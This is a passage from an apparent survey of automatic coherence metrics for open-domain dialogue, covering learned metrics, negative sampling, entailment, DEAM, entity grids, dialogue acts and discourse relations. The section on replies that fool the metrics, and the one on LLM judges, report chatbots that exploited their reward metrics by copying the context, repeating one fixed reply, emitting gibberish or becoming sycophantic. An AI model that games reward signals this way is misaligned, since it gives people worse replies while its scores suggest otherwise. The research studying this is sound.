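| Cosine of post and reply | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Trained network | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Network and reference score combined | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| One volunteer with another | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The trained network did only slightly better than plain cosine similarity on generated replies, but much better on retrieved ones. This may be because the retrieval system found its candidates by matching keywords, so most of them would already have been on topic and cosine similarity would have had little to distinguish them by. The network had probably learned something beyond similarity.

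Tao and colleagues describe the combined metric's correlation as near-human, which is generous. They compared the metric with the volunteers' average rating but compared the volunteers with each other in pairs, and a single person's ratings are noisier than an average. If every pair of the nine volunteers correlated at 0.49, each volunteer would correlate at about 0.66 with the average of the other eight.

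*Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (Ghazarian, Wei and colleagues, 2019) replaced RUBER's fixed word vectors with language-model vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. The new metric outperformed RUBER.

### What random negatives teach

Random negatives are not a bad idea in theory. Suppose a metric learns to classify replies from equal numbers of true and random ones. Its best possible score for a reply r in a context c is

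s(c, r) = p(r | c) / (p(r | c) + p(r))

Here p(r | c) is how likely people are to give the reply in that context, and p(r) is how common it is overall. In the earlier example, a specific reply such as the one about the sofa was 80 times as likely after the missed bus as in general, so its ideal score is 80/81, or 0.99. "I don't know" was four times as likely and scores 0.80. "So you can get home tonight" would score close to zero, because people say it in other conversations but hardly ever in this one. A perfect classifier would therefore reject replies that have the right topic but the wrong relation.

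Real metrics such as DEB fall short of this because on-topic replies are rare among random negatives. If one random reply in a thousand is about getting home, a metric that uses only the topic will classify the other 999 correctly, so learning the difference between "can" and "can't" would barely improve its accuracy.

BERT's original training included a task much like RUBER's, in which the model had to say whether two passages were consecutive or came from different documents. *ALBERT* (2019), which introduces a smaller relative of BERT, reports a controlled test of this training on ordinary prose. A model trained this way was 90.5% accurate on that task, but only 52.0% accurate at telling whether two consecutive passages were in the right order or swapped, no better than a model trained on neither task (53.3%). Swapping passages keeps the topic the same, so the model had learned to judge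 topic but not order. A model trained on swapped passages was 86.5% accurate on order and 78.9% accurate on the original task, which it had not been trained on. Training on the harder negatives therefore carried over to the easier ones, but not the other way round.

In *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) sorted the mistakes in on-topic replies into seven types, including wrong people or things, wrong times, lines that belong to the wrong speaker, and replies that do not address the context. In one example, a waiter asks what the customer would like for a main course, and the customer replies that they know how to make noodles and have taught a friend. Random negatives seldom contain such mistakes, and the few that happen to fit the context teach the metric to reject good replies.

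They then generated harder negatives automatically. One method blanks out parts of a sentence related to the context and has a language model fill the gaps as if the sentence belonged to a different conversation. Another gives a model keywords from the right context, or words related to them, but takes the rest of the conversation from a wrong context. For example, the context "We should visit the park today" and the keyword "license" produced "We will bring our license and documents."

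Training on these replies helped where random negatives had failed. With the keyword method, a BERT classifier's accuracy on DailyDialog++'s adversarial replies rose from 77.8% to 87.0%, and its accuracy on random ones stayed at 89.3%. The improvement on real chatbots' replies was smaller, with the classifier's correlation with 1,500 human ratings rising from 0.30 to 0.38. Training on negatives written by people gave the highest accuracy on the adversarial replies, 91.2%, but a correlation of only 0.35. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to invent the mistakes that models make.

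The metrics still tended to give low scores to good replies when a reader has to infer the contingency relation. For example, a person might reply to "Will you join us for the concert?" with "It is supposed to rain this week," because rain is a good reason not to go. Harder negatives do not help much with this, because the mistake is to reject a good reply.

### Entailment as a definition of coherence

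Another approach borrows its definition of coherence from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first text (the premise) supports a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (a neutral pair). Dziri and colleagues, whose similarity scores appeared earlier, also treated the conversation so far as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis, so a coherent reply would be one that the conversation supports.

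Strictly applied, this would reject many good replies. Missing the last bus does not make it true that you can sleep on our sofa, so the sofa reply is neutral in the logical sense, and so is "Where are you now?" Dziri and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the labels new meanings. From conversations between people playing invented characters, they built 1.1 million training pairs:

- "Entailment" pairs join a context to its real next turn.
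- "Neutral" pairs join it to a random line from another conversation or a generic reply such as "I don't know". More than half of the pairs are of this kind.
- "Contradiction" pairs join it to a jumble of words from the conversation. Dziri and colleagues also added contradictory sentence pairs from MultiNLI, an existing inference dataset.

This training is much closer to RUBER's than to training in logical inference. The model learns to separate real next turns from random ones, with jumbled sentences as additional negative examples. Only the MultiNLI pairs require it to detect contradictions.

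Dziri and colleagues tested their two entailment models on the same chatbot replies as their similarity measures, using the judges' majority rating on a four-point scale as the right answer. The better one, based on BERT, was 55% accurate on Reddit conversations and 50% on film subtitles. These figures are hard to interpret because a four-point scale does not map naturally onto three labels, and always guessing the most common label might do nearly as well. Dziri and colleagues report correlations with human ratings for the similarity measures but not for the entailment models.

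The judges rated replies labelled "entailment" highest, but they rated "neutral" replies lower than "contradiction" ones. The model often gave the neutral label to off-topic replies, which the judges disliked most. Again, the part of the scheme that seems to work is detecting a change of subject.

### Rewriting a conversation's meaning

Researchers had usually made incoherent conversations for training by shuffling turns or inserting lines from elsewhere. Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue in *DEAM* that these examples are too crude to represent the errors of advanced chatbots. DEAM instead changes a conversation's meaning but keeps it sounding fairly natural.

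Ghazarian and colleagues trained a classifier, RoBERTa, to tell real human conversations from altered ones. They made the altered ones by using a language model to convert real conversations into Abstract Meaning Representation, which turns a sentence into a graph. The nodes are concepts, such as "miss", "bus" and "I", and labelled links show how they are connected, for example who did the missing and what they missed. A program then altered the graphs, and a second language model turned them back into text. The coherence score is the classifier's estimated probability that a conversation is real.

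The program makes four kinds of change, which they illustrate with a chat about the children's programme *Sesame Street*:

- Contradiction: a negated or opposite copy of something already said appears elsewhere. A speaker who liked Oscar the Grouch for seeming realistic later hates him for not seeming realistic.
- Wrong reference: a pronoun or noun from the conversation replaces another pronoun, so "he" becomes "they" in a remark about Oscar.
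- Irrelevance: a concept from another utterance replaces the right one, so that "watched Sesame Street" becomes "listen to Sesame Street".
- Lower engagement: questions or details disappear. With "why is he green though?" gone, the next speaker's "He was once orange though" responds to nothing.

The last example is the closest to a failure between adjacent turns, because the second turn is unchanged and only its link to the first is missing.

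Ghazarian and colleagues compared DEAM's scores with people's coherence ratings on two datasets. FED has 125 conversations, some between people and some between a person and a chatbot (Mitsuku or Meena). DSTC9 has 2,200 conversations between people and chatbots. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained DynaEval, the main competing metric, on conversations with one turn replaced or one speaker's turns shuffled.

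| Metric | Correlation with coherence ratings, FED | Correlation with coherence ratings, DSTC9 |
|---|---|---|
| DynaEval's own model and negatives | −0.36 | −0.03 |
| RoBERTa with DynaEval's negatives | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| RoBERTa with DEAM's negatives | 0.47 | 0.19 |

All three used the same human conversations as good examples. Changing the model made a much bigger difference than changing the negatives, though DynaEval's model did better, at 0.17 on FED, when trained on the data its designers had used. FED has only 125 conversations, so chance could account for some of the gap between 0.32 and 0.47. DEAM's correlation of 0.19 on DSTC9 means its scores account for less than 4% of the variation in ratings, so the metric is not much use for judging a single conversation in that dataset.

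Ghazarian and colleagues also removed each kind of edit in turn. The correlation on FED fell from 0.47 to 0.34 without the engagement edits, to 0.35 without the irrelevance edits, and to 0.41 without the wrong-reference edits.

The cross-test is the best evidence that classifiers learn different things from different kinds of negatives. Classifiers trained on shuffled or replaced turns did no better than guessing on DEAM's altered conversations, but the classifier trained on DEAM's alterations could often recognise the shuffled ones. A metric that is good at detecting scrambled conversations can therefore fail to detect one in which a speaker changes their mind for no reason.

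Part of DEAM's success may also come from its classifier learning to recognise damaged text instead of incoherence. Its negatives have all been through two language models, which convert conversations to graphs and back, but its real conversations have not. The graphs lose details such as verb tense, and Ghazarian and colleagues found damaged sentences, including one in which a basketball player who "was really hated" became one who "really hated". Such damage would not explain DEAM's success on shuffled conversations, which never went through the graphs. Converting the real conversations to graphs and back without otherwise changing them would be a good control.

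DEAM also scores whole conversations, so its results are only indirect evidence about whether a reply follows from the last turn. Its four types of fault leave out replies that are not sensible, which were common in the 50 poor conversations that Ghazarian and colleagues examined. They left this fault for later because reproducing it would mostly require outside knowledge.

### Which relations the negatives cover

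The table gives a good reply to "I missed the last bus home" for each of the four classes of relation, along with a bad reply on the same subject.

| Class | Follows | Does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency | So you can't get home tonight | So you can get home tonight |
| Comparison | But the trains run until two | But the trains stopped at ten |
| Expansion | In fact, you missed it by an hour | In fact, the last bus home is red |
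| Temporal | Then you rang me from the bus stop | Then you set off for the bus stop |

None of these studies reports results by relation, so the following is an inference from the training data. Training on random negatives would do little to improve a metric's scores on any of the four pairs, because every reply in the table is about getting home.

Dziri and colleagues' model might reject the bad contingency reply, which contradicts what the first speaker said. Only the MultiNLI pairs in its training data would help it do this. The other three bad replies don't contradict anything.

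DEAM's training also covers contradiction, and its irrelevance edits might help with the red bus example. DEAM is weakest on temporal relations, because its graphs omit verb tense and none of its edits puts events in the wrong order. The negative examples from Gupta and colleagues include wrong times, so they are better suited to temporal relations.

None of these methods targets comparison, which is different from contradiction. "The trains run until two" is a comparison, but it contradicts nothing the first speaker said. A reply can also contradict the previous turn and make perfect sense, as in "No you didn't, it's still at the stop." DEAM's contradictions are meant to show speakers contradicting themselves, but if the negated copy lands in the other speaker's turn, the metric may learn to penalize ordinary disagreement.

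Comparison would not be hard to add. The graphs mark concession with its own node, such as the one "though" produces in the *Sesame Street* chat. Replacing the surprising fact with an expected one would produce replies like the one about the trains stopping at ten.

### Replies that fool the metrics

A metric's correlation with human ratings shows how closely the two agree on the replies that chatbots usually give. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) looked for unusual replies that would still score well. They further trained Blenderbot, an open-domain chatbot, by reinforcement learning with a metric's score as the reward. If the metric measured quality, this training should have improved the chatbot's replies.

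They did this for six metrics on three collections of conversations, repeating each run ten times. The chatbot ended up copying the context (sometimes with small changes such as "I" for "you"), giving the same reply to everything, or putting words from the context into a fixed template. The table shows three of the metrics on everyday English conversations.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Average score of human replies | Average score of the chatbot's new habit | The habit |
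|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR (retrieval version) | 0.56 | 0.928 | 0.998 | Copying the context |
| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.898 | 0.985 | Always wishing the user luck and asking "What kind of car did you get?" |
| ATT | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 0.435 | A string of exclamation marks and mild swearing |

A high correlation with people's ratings did little to protect a metric from being exploited. The retrieval version of USR had one of the highest correlations, yet it scored copied text above human replies. Copying is an obvious way to exploit a metric that has learned to look for a shared topic, because text copied from the context has the same topic. ATT was the only metric not vulnerable to copying, but it gave its highest scores to gibberish.

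Some of the winning replies would be reasonable in a single conversation. On conversations about emotional experiences, one metric scored highest a reply that said sorry and asked what had happened, which would be a good reply to someone who had missed the last bus. "You missed the last bus home?" would also be a reasonable way to check what they said. These replies become absurd only when a chatbot gives them every time, which a metric that scores one reply at a time cannot penalise. The question about the car and the exclamation marks, however, are plain failures.

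The experiment shows that developers should not train a chatbot on the score from such a metric without checking the results by hand. Deriu and colleagues knew of no remedy for the metrics' weaknesses. The metrics may still be useful for scoring ordinary replies, because ordinary chatbots aren't trained to exploit those weaknesses.

### Learned metrics alongside LLM judges

Many researchers now use a large language model (LLM) as a judge to rate replies. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) places learned metrics between reference-based scores and LLM judges in the history of dialogue evaluation, and notes that researchers validate all three by their agreement with human judgment. An LLM judge that can infer why rain might keep someone from a concert should make fewer of the mistakes described above, and it doesn't need to be trained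 on negative replies.

Training a model on a judge's score can still make its replies worse. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to predict the next turn in everyday conversations. An LLM judge rewarded replies that were similar in meaning to the real one and included all of its information. The judge's scores rose steadily, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 for a version that reasoned before replying. But when people compared the model's replies with the real ones, the judge-trained versions won none of the comparisons, whereas the model had won 36.5% before this training. It had become wordy and too eager to agree. The judge also had 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have been harder to exploit.

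Learned metrics remain useful where speed and cost matter, such as when choosing among a chatbot's candidate replies during a conversation or cleaning millions of training examples. Some researchers also still use them in evaluations. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025), which studies dialogue skills in the Pythia family of language models, uses trained metrics, including one for coherence, as well as GPT-4 as a judge. Zhao and colleagues combine their small trained model with a large language model in one evaluation method.

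Trained metrics and LLM judges are also merging. According to *SIT-Eval* (2026), a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues cut the cost of using several LLM judges by training a single evaluator to imitate them. This evaluator's training labels come from the judges' verdicts, so its developers no longer have to choose negative replies, but it will also learn the judges' errors.

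## Metrics built on entities and dialogue acts

A learned metric such as RUBER gives a score without showing what produced it. An older approach uses features of a conversation that anyone can inspect, namely its entities (the people, places and things that speakers mention) and its dialogue acts (such as asking, answering or agreeing). If sensible conversations show regular patterns in these features, a program can score a new conversation by how well it matches those patterns.

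### The entity grid

*Modeling Local Coherence* (Barzilay and Lapata, 2008) introduced the entity grid for written text, and other researchers later applied it to conversation. For a conversation, the grid is a table with a row for each turn and a column for each entity. Each cell gives the entity's grammatical role in that turn: S for subject, O for direct object, X for any other role, and a dash if the turn does not mention the entity.

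Suppose one speaker says "I missed the last bus home" and the other asks "Did the bus leave early?" The answer is "No, the driver shut the doors", and the next turn is "You can sleep on our sofa". Leaving out the speakers themselves, the grid is:

| Turn | bus | driver | doors | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O | – | – | – |
| 2 | S | – | – | – |
| 3 | – | S | O | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | X |

The model works from the transitions down each column. The bus goes from O to S between turns 1 and 2, for example. With m columns and n rows there are m(n − 1) transitions between neighbouring rows, and the share of each kind is

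share(a → b) = (number of transitions from a to b) / (m(n − 1))

This grid has 4 × 3 = 12 transitions. Five go from – to –, a share of 0.42, and one goes from O to S, a share of 0.08. Four symbols allow 16 kinds of transition, so any conversation can be represented as a list of 16 shares. Swapping turns 2 and 3 would change the list, since the bus would no longer come up in consecutive turns and the O → S transition would disappear.

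Barzilay and Lapata made copies of each document with its sentences in random order and trained a classifier to rank the original above the copies, so nobody had to decide in advance which entity transitions are good. Cervone (2020), in *Computational models of coherence for open-domain dialogue*, reproduces their example of a business story in which Microsoft appears in all four sentences, three times as subject and once as object. Coherent text tends to keep a few entities in prominent roles like this, and shuffling the sentences usually scatters them.

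The 16 numbers contain no information about which entity is which or what the turns state about them. Suppose the reply to the turn about the missed bus is "My last home had a bus in the garden". A program that matches nouns would treat the two buses as one entity, with an O-to-O transition. The reply "You can sleep on our sofa" drops the bus and introduces a new entity. A model that has learned to reward continuity would score the garden reply higher, although the sofa reply is more coherent.

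### Dialogue acts and the shuffling test

*Coherence Models for Dialogue* (Cervone, Stepanov and Riccardi, 2018) gives an example in which one speaker asks "Do you have dogs?" and the other replies "What is the average height of dogs?" The grid would rate this exchange as coherent because both turns mention dogs, although the question goes unanswered. Cervone and colleagues therefore added dialogue acts. They calculated the share of each transition between acts, such as from a yes-no question to a "no" answer, as the grid does for grammatical roles.

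They tried this on the Switchboard phone calls, on calls to a British Telecom help desk, and on recorded meetings. They used two tests:

- In the shuffling test, a model compares a real conversation with 20 copies whose turns are in random order. Its accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it scores the real conversation higher, so guessing gives 50%.
- In the insertion test, the researchers take out one turn and put it back in ten random places. The model succeeds if the original position scores highest, so guessing gives about 9%.

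| Features | Switchboard, shuffling | Switchboard, insertion | Help desk, shuffling | Help desk, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities with grammatical roles | 64.8% | 12.1% | 65.3% | 18.8% |
| Entities, present or absent | 70.7% | 10.7% | 72.0% | 23.5% |
| Acts only | 99.8% | 45.5% | 91.5% | 41.4% |
| Acts and entities (present or absent) | 99.8% | 45.6% | 92.5% | 42.7% |

Dialogue acts did far better than entities, and adding entities to acts made no statistically significant difference overall. Grammatical roles were mostly unhelpful outside the meeting dialogues, which have longer turns. Cervone and colleagues had expected this, because spoken turns are often short and parsers work poorly without punctuation.

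The near-perfect shuffling score is less impressive because Switchboard calls are long. They average 109 turns, so a shuffle breaks about a hundred links between adjacent turns, and a model needs to detect only some of them. Accuracy was lower on the help desk calls, which average about 11 turns. Cervone and colleagues concluded that the shuffling test might be too easy for dialogue.

People assigned the dialogue acts by hand, and their labels also reveal part of what the metric is supposed to work out. The Switchboard labels include "no answer" and "statement expanding a yes-no answer", so a shuffled call is easy to detect from the labels alone because it is full of answers with no question before them. In an example from Cervone's thesis, someone asks "Where is Michael?" and hears "The train left the station". An annotator who knows that Michael was catching that train would label the reply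 as an answer, while another might label it as an unrelated statement. To choose the label, the annotator must first decide whether the reply follows, which is the decision that the metric is supposed to make. Cervone and colleagues did not test their models with automatic labels, which were then a little over 75% accurate on Switchboard.

### Predicting how people rate the next turn

Shuffling the turns of a phone call also does a poor job of reproducing a chatbot's mistakes. Cervone and Riccardi came closer with the Switchboard Coherence corpus, whose average ratings, discussed earlier, showed that topic accounts for only part of what makes a turn fit. Each context, of one to ten turns, came with seven candidates for the next turn: the real one, three from later in the same call and three from other calls. Five people rated each candidate from 1 to 3, where 2 meant that they were not sure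 it fitted. They gave the lowest rating in 53% of cases, the highest in 29% and the middle one in only about 18%. In a trial on five dialogues, each rater's scores correlated at 0.78 on average with the mean of the others', so people broadly agreed about which turns fitted.

Cervone and Riccardi then used regression to predict the ratings from the dialogue acts in a candidate and the number of entities it shared with the context or introduced. The multiple correlation with the ratings was 0.26 for entities alone, 0.29 for acts alone, and 0.41 for both together. If 0.41 is a correlation, as the name implies, entities and acts together account for about 17% of the variation in ratings. The paper's wording is ambiguous, however, and 0.41 may already be the share of variation, which would make it 41%.

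Candidates received higher ratings when they shared entities with the context or were acknowledgements such as "Uh-huh", and lower ratings when they were statements of fact or opinion. Cervone and Riccardi suggest that a statement sharing no entities with the context often brings in something unrelated, whereas an acknowledgement usually mentions no entities at all. Acknowledgements also fit after almost anything, so a metric that learned to favor them could reward the generic replies that made early neural chatbots dull.

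Finally, they trained neural networks whose only inputs were the entity words, the hand-labelled acts and who was speaking. The networks learned to rank the real next turn above random turns from other calls. They were then tested on new calls and on the human ratings. For the ratings, accuracy is the share of differently rated pairs that a network ordered correctly. Guessing gives 50% on both tests.

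| Input | Real turn against random turns | Order of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 56.9% | 50.4% |
| Acts | 74.1% | 56.0% |
| Both | 77.3% | 61.1% |

Entities alone were useless for predicting the ratings, but combining them with dialogue acts improved on acts alone by about five points. The ratings test is harder partly because it includes pairs of wrong turns that people rated only slightly differently. Even so, 61% is too low for judging a single reply.

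Using random turns from later in the same call as negative replies, which stay closer to the topic, lowered the result from 61.1% to 58.5%. Harder negative replies had helped other metrics, but some of these later turns probably fitted by chance and trained the network to reject good candidates.

An example in Cervone's thesis shows what entities and dialogue acts each contribute. One speaker guesses that the other is from Iowa, who replies that they are from California and, before that, Utah. People gave the top rating of 3.0 to the next reply, "I didn't know anyone ever moved from California to Iowa?" The entity network ranked it first, but the act network ranked it fourth and put "at least at the end" first, which people gave the lowest possible rating. With both inputs, the network ranked the California reply first and "at least at the end" last.

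### Doing without hand-labelled acts

A new chatbot's conversations will not have hand-labelled dialogue acts. *Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels* (Mesgar, Bücker and Gurevych, 2020) uses such labels only in training, so the trained network can score a conversation from its text alone. The network turns all the words of each utterance into a vector, and it learns from the same vectors both to predict the utterance's act and to score a real conversation above a damaged copy.

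They damaged conversations by shuffling every utterance, moving one utterance, replacing one with a line from another conversation, or shuffling only one speaker's utterances. In an example of the last method, someone introduces their uncle Charles and the other person replies "He must be very brave" before hearing that he is a captain. Later, the question "What does he do?" gets the answer "Exactly!"

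The table compares the network with a grid that used hand-labelled acts even when scoring. Guessing gives 50%.

| Damage | DailyDialog, grid with acts | DailyDialog, network | Switchboard, grid with acts | Switchboard, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All utterances shuffled | 71.7% | 95.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| One utterance moved | 60.9% | 88.2% | 73.7% | 85.0% |
| One utterance replaced | 68.5% | 83.0% | 75.6% | 58.7% |
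| One speaker's utterances shuffled | 67.2% | 88.6% | 99.8% | 97.1% |

On DailyDialog, the network scored highest on every test. A version not trained on dialogue acts scored only one to five points lower, so most of the advantage came from using all the words instead of just the entities. On Switchboard, training on dialogue acts added four to eight points.

The grid did much worse on DailyDialog, where people had labelled the acts with only four categories (inform, question, directive and commissive) instead of Switchboard's 42. This fits the suspicion that the grid's results on Switchboard depended heavily on its detailed labels, although DailyDialog's conversations are also far shorter, at about eight utterances.

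Of these tests, replacing one utterance most closely resembles a chatbot's failure to follow the previous turn. On Switchboard, the network did worst on this test, where one utterance from another dialogue is hard to find among about 190. Mesgar and colleagues left comparing their scores with human ratings for future work.

### Centering theory and conversations between recent models

Centering theory, which Barbara Grosz and colleagues set out in 1995, specifies in advance which transitions are good, whereas the entity grid learns this from data. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) describes the theory as an influential early account of which entity is prominent in each utterance. The theory ranks the entities in an utterance by grammatical role, with subjects usually first. The centre, which links two adjacent utterances, is the highest-ranked entity from the first that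 appears again in the second. Coherence is strongest when the centre stays the same and remains the top-ranked entity.

Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, used the theory to score conversations between language models. The models played games in pairs, each with information that the other lacked. In one game, each model had a different position from the same chess match, and together they had to work out which came earlier. Software found the noun phrases in each turn and classified each step between turns:

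| Transition | Centre | Is the centre also the top-ranked entity? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Same as before | Yes | 3 |
| Retain | Same as before | No | 2 |
| Smooth shift | New | Yes | 1 |
| Rough shift | New, or none | No | 0 |

The coherence score is the average number of points per transition:

CS = 3C + 2R + SS

C, R and SS are the proportions of continue, retain and smooth-shift transitions, so the score runs from 0 to 3. After "I missed the last bus home", the reply "The last bus home is red" should count as a smooth shift and score one point. The reply "You can sleep on our sofa" shares no noun phrase with the previous turn, so it counts as a rough shift and scores zero.

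Most combinations of model and game scored between 1 and 2. Letting a model reason before each turn improved its results in some games but made its conversations significantly less coherent by this measure. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that much of the coherence was formulaic. In a game where the players look for a person they both know, a turn might end "Do you know a Pisces?" and the next begin "I don't know a Pisces". This repetition raises the score but does not show that the players are making progress.

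One conversation in that game contains a better example of a failure between turns. A model playing Bob asks if Alice knows anyone who is a Leo. The model playing Alice replies that it knows two, one of whom works at Tesla, and asks if Bob knows an Ethan who works at Tesla. Ethan sounds like the Leo from Tesla, but Alice's records list him as a Cancer. Alice changed the subject without signalling it, and tracking entities would not reveal the change because Tesla appears in both her answer and her question.

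Human results cast doubt on the score itself. In a game of picking out a described photograph, people averaged 0.86, higher than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning. Eisenstein and colleagues treat this as a sign that people talk more coherently. But people scored less than a third of the maximum even though they succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, using about 60 words per game. Part of the reason may be that a turn such as "Okay" contains no entity. Under the scoring rules, it counts as a rough shift, and so does the next turn, which has no entity to link back to.

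The people also spoke aloud, chose among more photographs and had no word limit, so the comparison is rough. The models scored for coherence include Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o, which are more than a year older than the leading chatbots of late 2026.

### Which relations leave a trace

Dialogue acts are best at capturing links in which one turn responds to another, such as a question and its answer, a clarification question or an acknowledgement. These links are a large part of conversation. In calls from the same Switchboard collection, López Cortez and Jacobs found them more often across speakers than within one speaker's talk. Acts are a sensible feature to measure for failures of this kind, such as the question about the height of dogs.

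Entities and dialogue acts often don't capture cause, contrast or order in time. After a missed bus, "So you can't get home tonight" makes sense and "So you can get home tonight" doesn't, but both are statements that mention the same things in the same roles. A program whose only inputs are entities and acts must therefore give them the same score, however well it is trained. The same is true of "But the trains run until two" and "But the trains stopped at ten", and of "Then you rang me from the bus stop" and "Then you set off for the bus stop", where again only the first of each pair makes sense.

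An expansion is more likely to show up as a repeated entity, because giving more detail usually means mentioning the same thing again. But counting repeated entities can favor the worse reply. "In fact, the last bus home is red" repeats the bus, while the better reply, "In fact, you missed it by an hour", refers to the bus only as "it", so the link is lost unless the program works out what the pronoun refers to.

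The hardest case is a causal reply that mentions nothing from the previous turn, such as "You stayed for one more drink" to explain why the other speaker missed the bus. Its only entity is new, and its act is a plain statement. In Cervone and Riccardi's regression, sharing no entities and being a statement both lower a reply's predicted rating, so "Uh-huh" would probably score higher. The nonsensical reply "You paid for one more fence" has the same grid row and dialogue act as the reply about the drink.

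More detailed features would help in some cases. "You can sleep on our sofa" is an offer, and a model could learn that people often respond to bad news with offers, but this would not distinguish it from "You can borrow our lawnmower," which is also an offer. A grid could also link related entities, so that a mention of a taxi would connect to an earlier mention of a bus. Cervone and colleagues report that an extension of this kind improved the original grid little, and it would not connect a drink with a bus unless the program also represented the idea of staying out too late.

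Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, argue that a coherence model needs both entities and discourse relations. Their example is a short text about a strike that keeps a man called John from reaching the airport. Its second and third sentences share no entity but are connected because the third gives an instance of what the second describes. Relations alone are not enough either, because if the last sentence began "So, Maria couldn't get to the airport", the causal relation might still hold, but the reader would lose track of whom the text was about.

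Liu and Strube gave models the text together with its entity links and discourse relations, which were labelled automatically using the Penn Discourse Treebank's scheme. These models assessed coherence significantly better than strong existing ones. They were tested on forum posts, emails, reviews, stories and student essays, so it is still unclear how much combining entities and relations would help in judging a reply to another speaker.

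## Labelling the relation between two turns automatically

Entities and dialogue acts are indirect evidence that a reply follows from the previous turn. A program could instead try to label the relation between the two turns as contingency, comparison, expansion, temporal or "no relation". If the first turn is "I missed the last bus home", the program should label the reply "You'll need a taxi" as contingency and the reply "My last home had a bus in the garden" as no relation.

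Labelling the relation between two turns is the most direct automatic way to measure whether a reply follows from the turn before it. It is hard to do because most relations between turns have no connective to mark them.

### Counting the words that mark a link

The cheapest version only searches replies for words that tend to signal a link. Pierre, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Discourse Modeling of Conversations*, trained a recurrent sequence-to-sequence model on film subtitles, in versions that read between one and seven previous turns. They then searched 100,000 outputs for three kinds of marker:

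- Deixis: words that point to a place or time in the context, such as "here", "then" and "that".
- Anaphora: third-person pronouns, such as "she" and "them".
- Logical consequence: an opening such as "so", "therefore", "but" or "if".

| Previous turns read | Outputs with deixis | Outputs with anaphora | Outputs with logical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 6.1% | 0.05% |
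| 3 | 16.3% | 9.9% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 7.2% | 0.34% |
| 7 | 5.0% | 9.3% | 0.12% |

Pierre and colleagues conclude that more context generally makes the markers more likely, though the rates fluctuate. They did not count the markers in the human lines, so it is unclear whether any of these rates is too low.

The count also includes markers that don't fit. "So you can get home tonight" would count as a logical consequence, although it draws the wrong conclusion from a missed bus. "You'll need a taxi" is a reasonable conclusion, but it would not be counted because it has no marker.

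### Making labelled pairs out of connectives

A classifier needs thousands of examples to learn to label implicit relations, which have no connective, and annotating them by hand is slow. Ma, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Discourse Relation Identification for Open-domain Dialogues*, made the examples automatically, using an idea from 2002. A program finds two clauses joined by "because", records the relation as contingency, and deletes "because". This leaves a pair of clauses that looks like an implicit relation but already has a label.

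Their procedure had five steps:

1. They listed connectives that signal a single class more than 95% of the time in the Penn Discourse Treebank. This ruled out "since", which can be temporal or causal.
2. They kept the connectives that a writer can usually omit without changing the meaning, again judging by the treebank. This left 27, including "but" and "however" for comparison, "because" and "so" for contingency, "and" and "for example" for expansion, and "then" and "later" for temporal relations.
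3. They searched the Edina corpus, a set of 24,165 social conversations on 23 topics, for two patterns. In one, the connective is in the middle of an utterance. In the other, it opens an utterance and links it to the one in the turn before.
4. They discarded doubtful matches, for example where either side was not a full sentence.
5. They deleted the connective and kept its class as the label.

For example, "they had a $5 off the price, so i bought it" became the contingency pair "they had a $5 off the price" and "i bought it". Ma and colleagues named the resulting dataset Edina-DR. Its mix of classes differs greatly from that of the treebank's implicit pairs.

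| Class | Edina-DR | Share | Treebank, implicit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 20,823 | 74% | 1,799 | 15% |
| Contingency | 5,080 | 18% | 2,243 | 19% |
| Expansion | 1,580 | 6% | 6,933 | 59% |
| Temporal | 452 | 2% | 759 | 6% |
| Total reported | 27,998 | | 11,734 | |

The four Edina-DR classes add up to 27,935, so 63 pairs are unaccounted for, too few to matter here.

An expert checked 400 of the pairs and found no relation in 12% of them. Ma and colleagues report that 88% of the automatic labels matched the expert's, but it is unclear whether they mean 88% of all the pairs checked or only of those with a relation. If they mean all the pairs, every pair with a relation was labelled correctly. If they mean only those with a relation, about 77% of the whole sample was labelled correctly.

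They tested on 400 expert-labelled pairs. One of their classifiers was a neural network designed for the treebank. Another version also received features from SlugBot, the Alexa Prize chatbot, including each utterance's dialogue act, intent, topic and entity types.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, trained and tested on the treebank | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Simple classifier with dialogue features only, Edina-DR | 0.64 | 0.68 |
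| Neural network, Edina-DR | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Neural network with dialogue features, Edina-DR | 0.81 | 0.77 |

### What an accuracy of 80% is worth

About 74% of the pairs in Edina-DR are comparisons. If the test set has the same mix, a program that always outputs "comparison" would be right about 74% of the time. The neural network, at 80% accuracy, would remove less than a quarter of that program's errors, and the simple classifier would do worse than the program. The extra dialogue features raised accuracy by one percentage point, or four pairs in 400.

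The F1 of 0.76 is harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues do not say how they averaged it over the classes. If they weighted each class by its size, always guessing "comparison" would score about 0.64, and 0.76 is a modest improvement. If they weighted all four classes equally, the same guess would score about 0.21, and the improvement is large.

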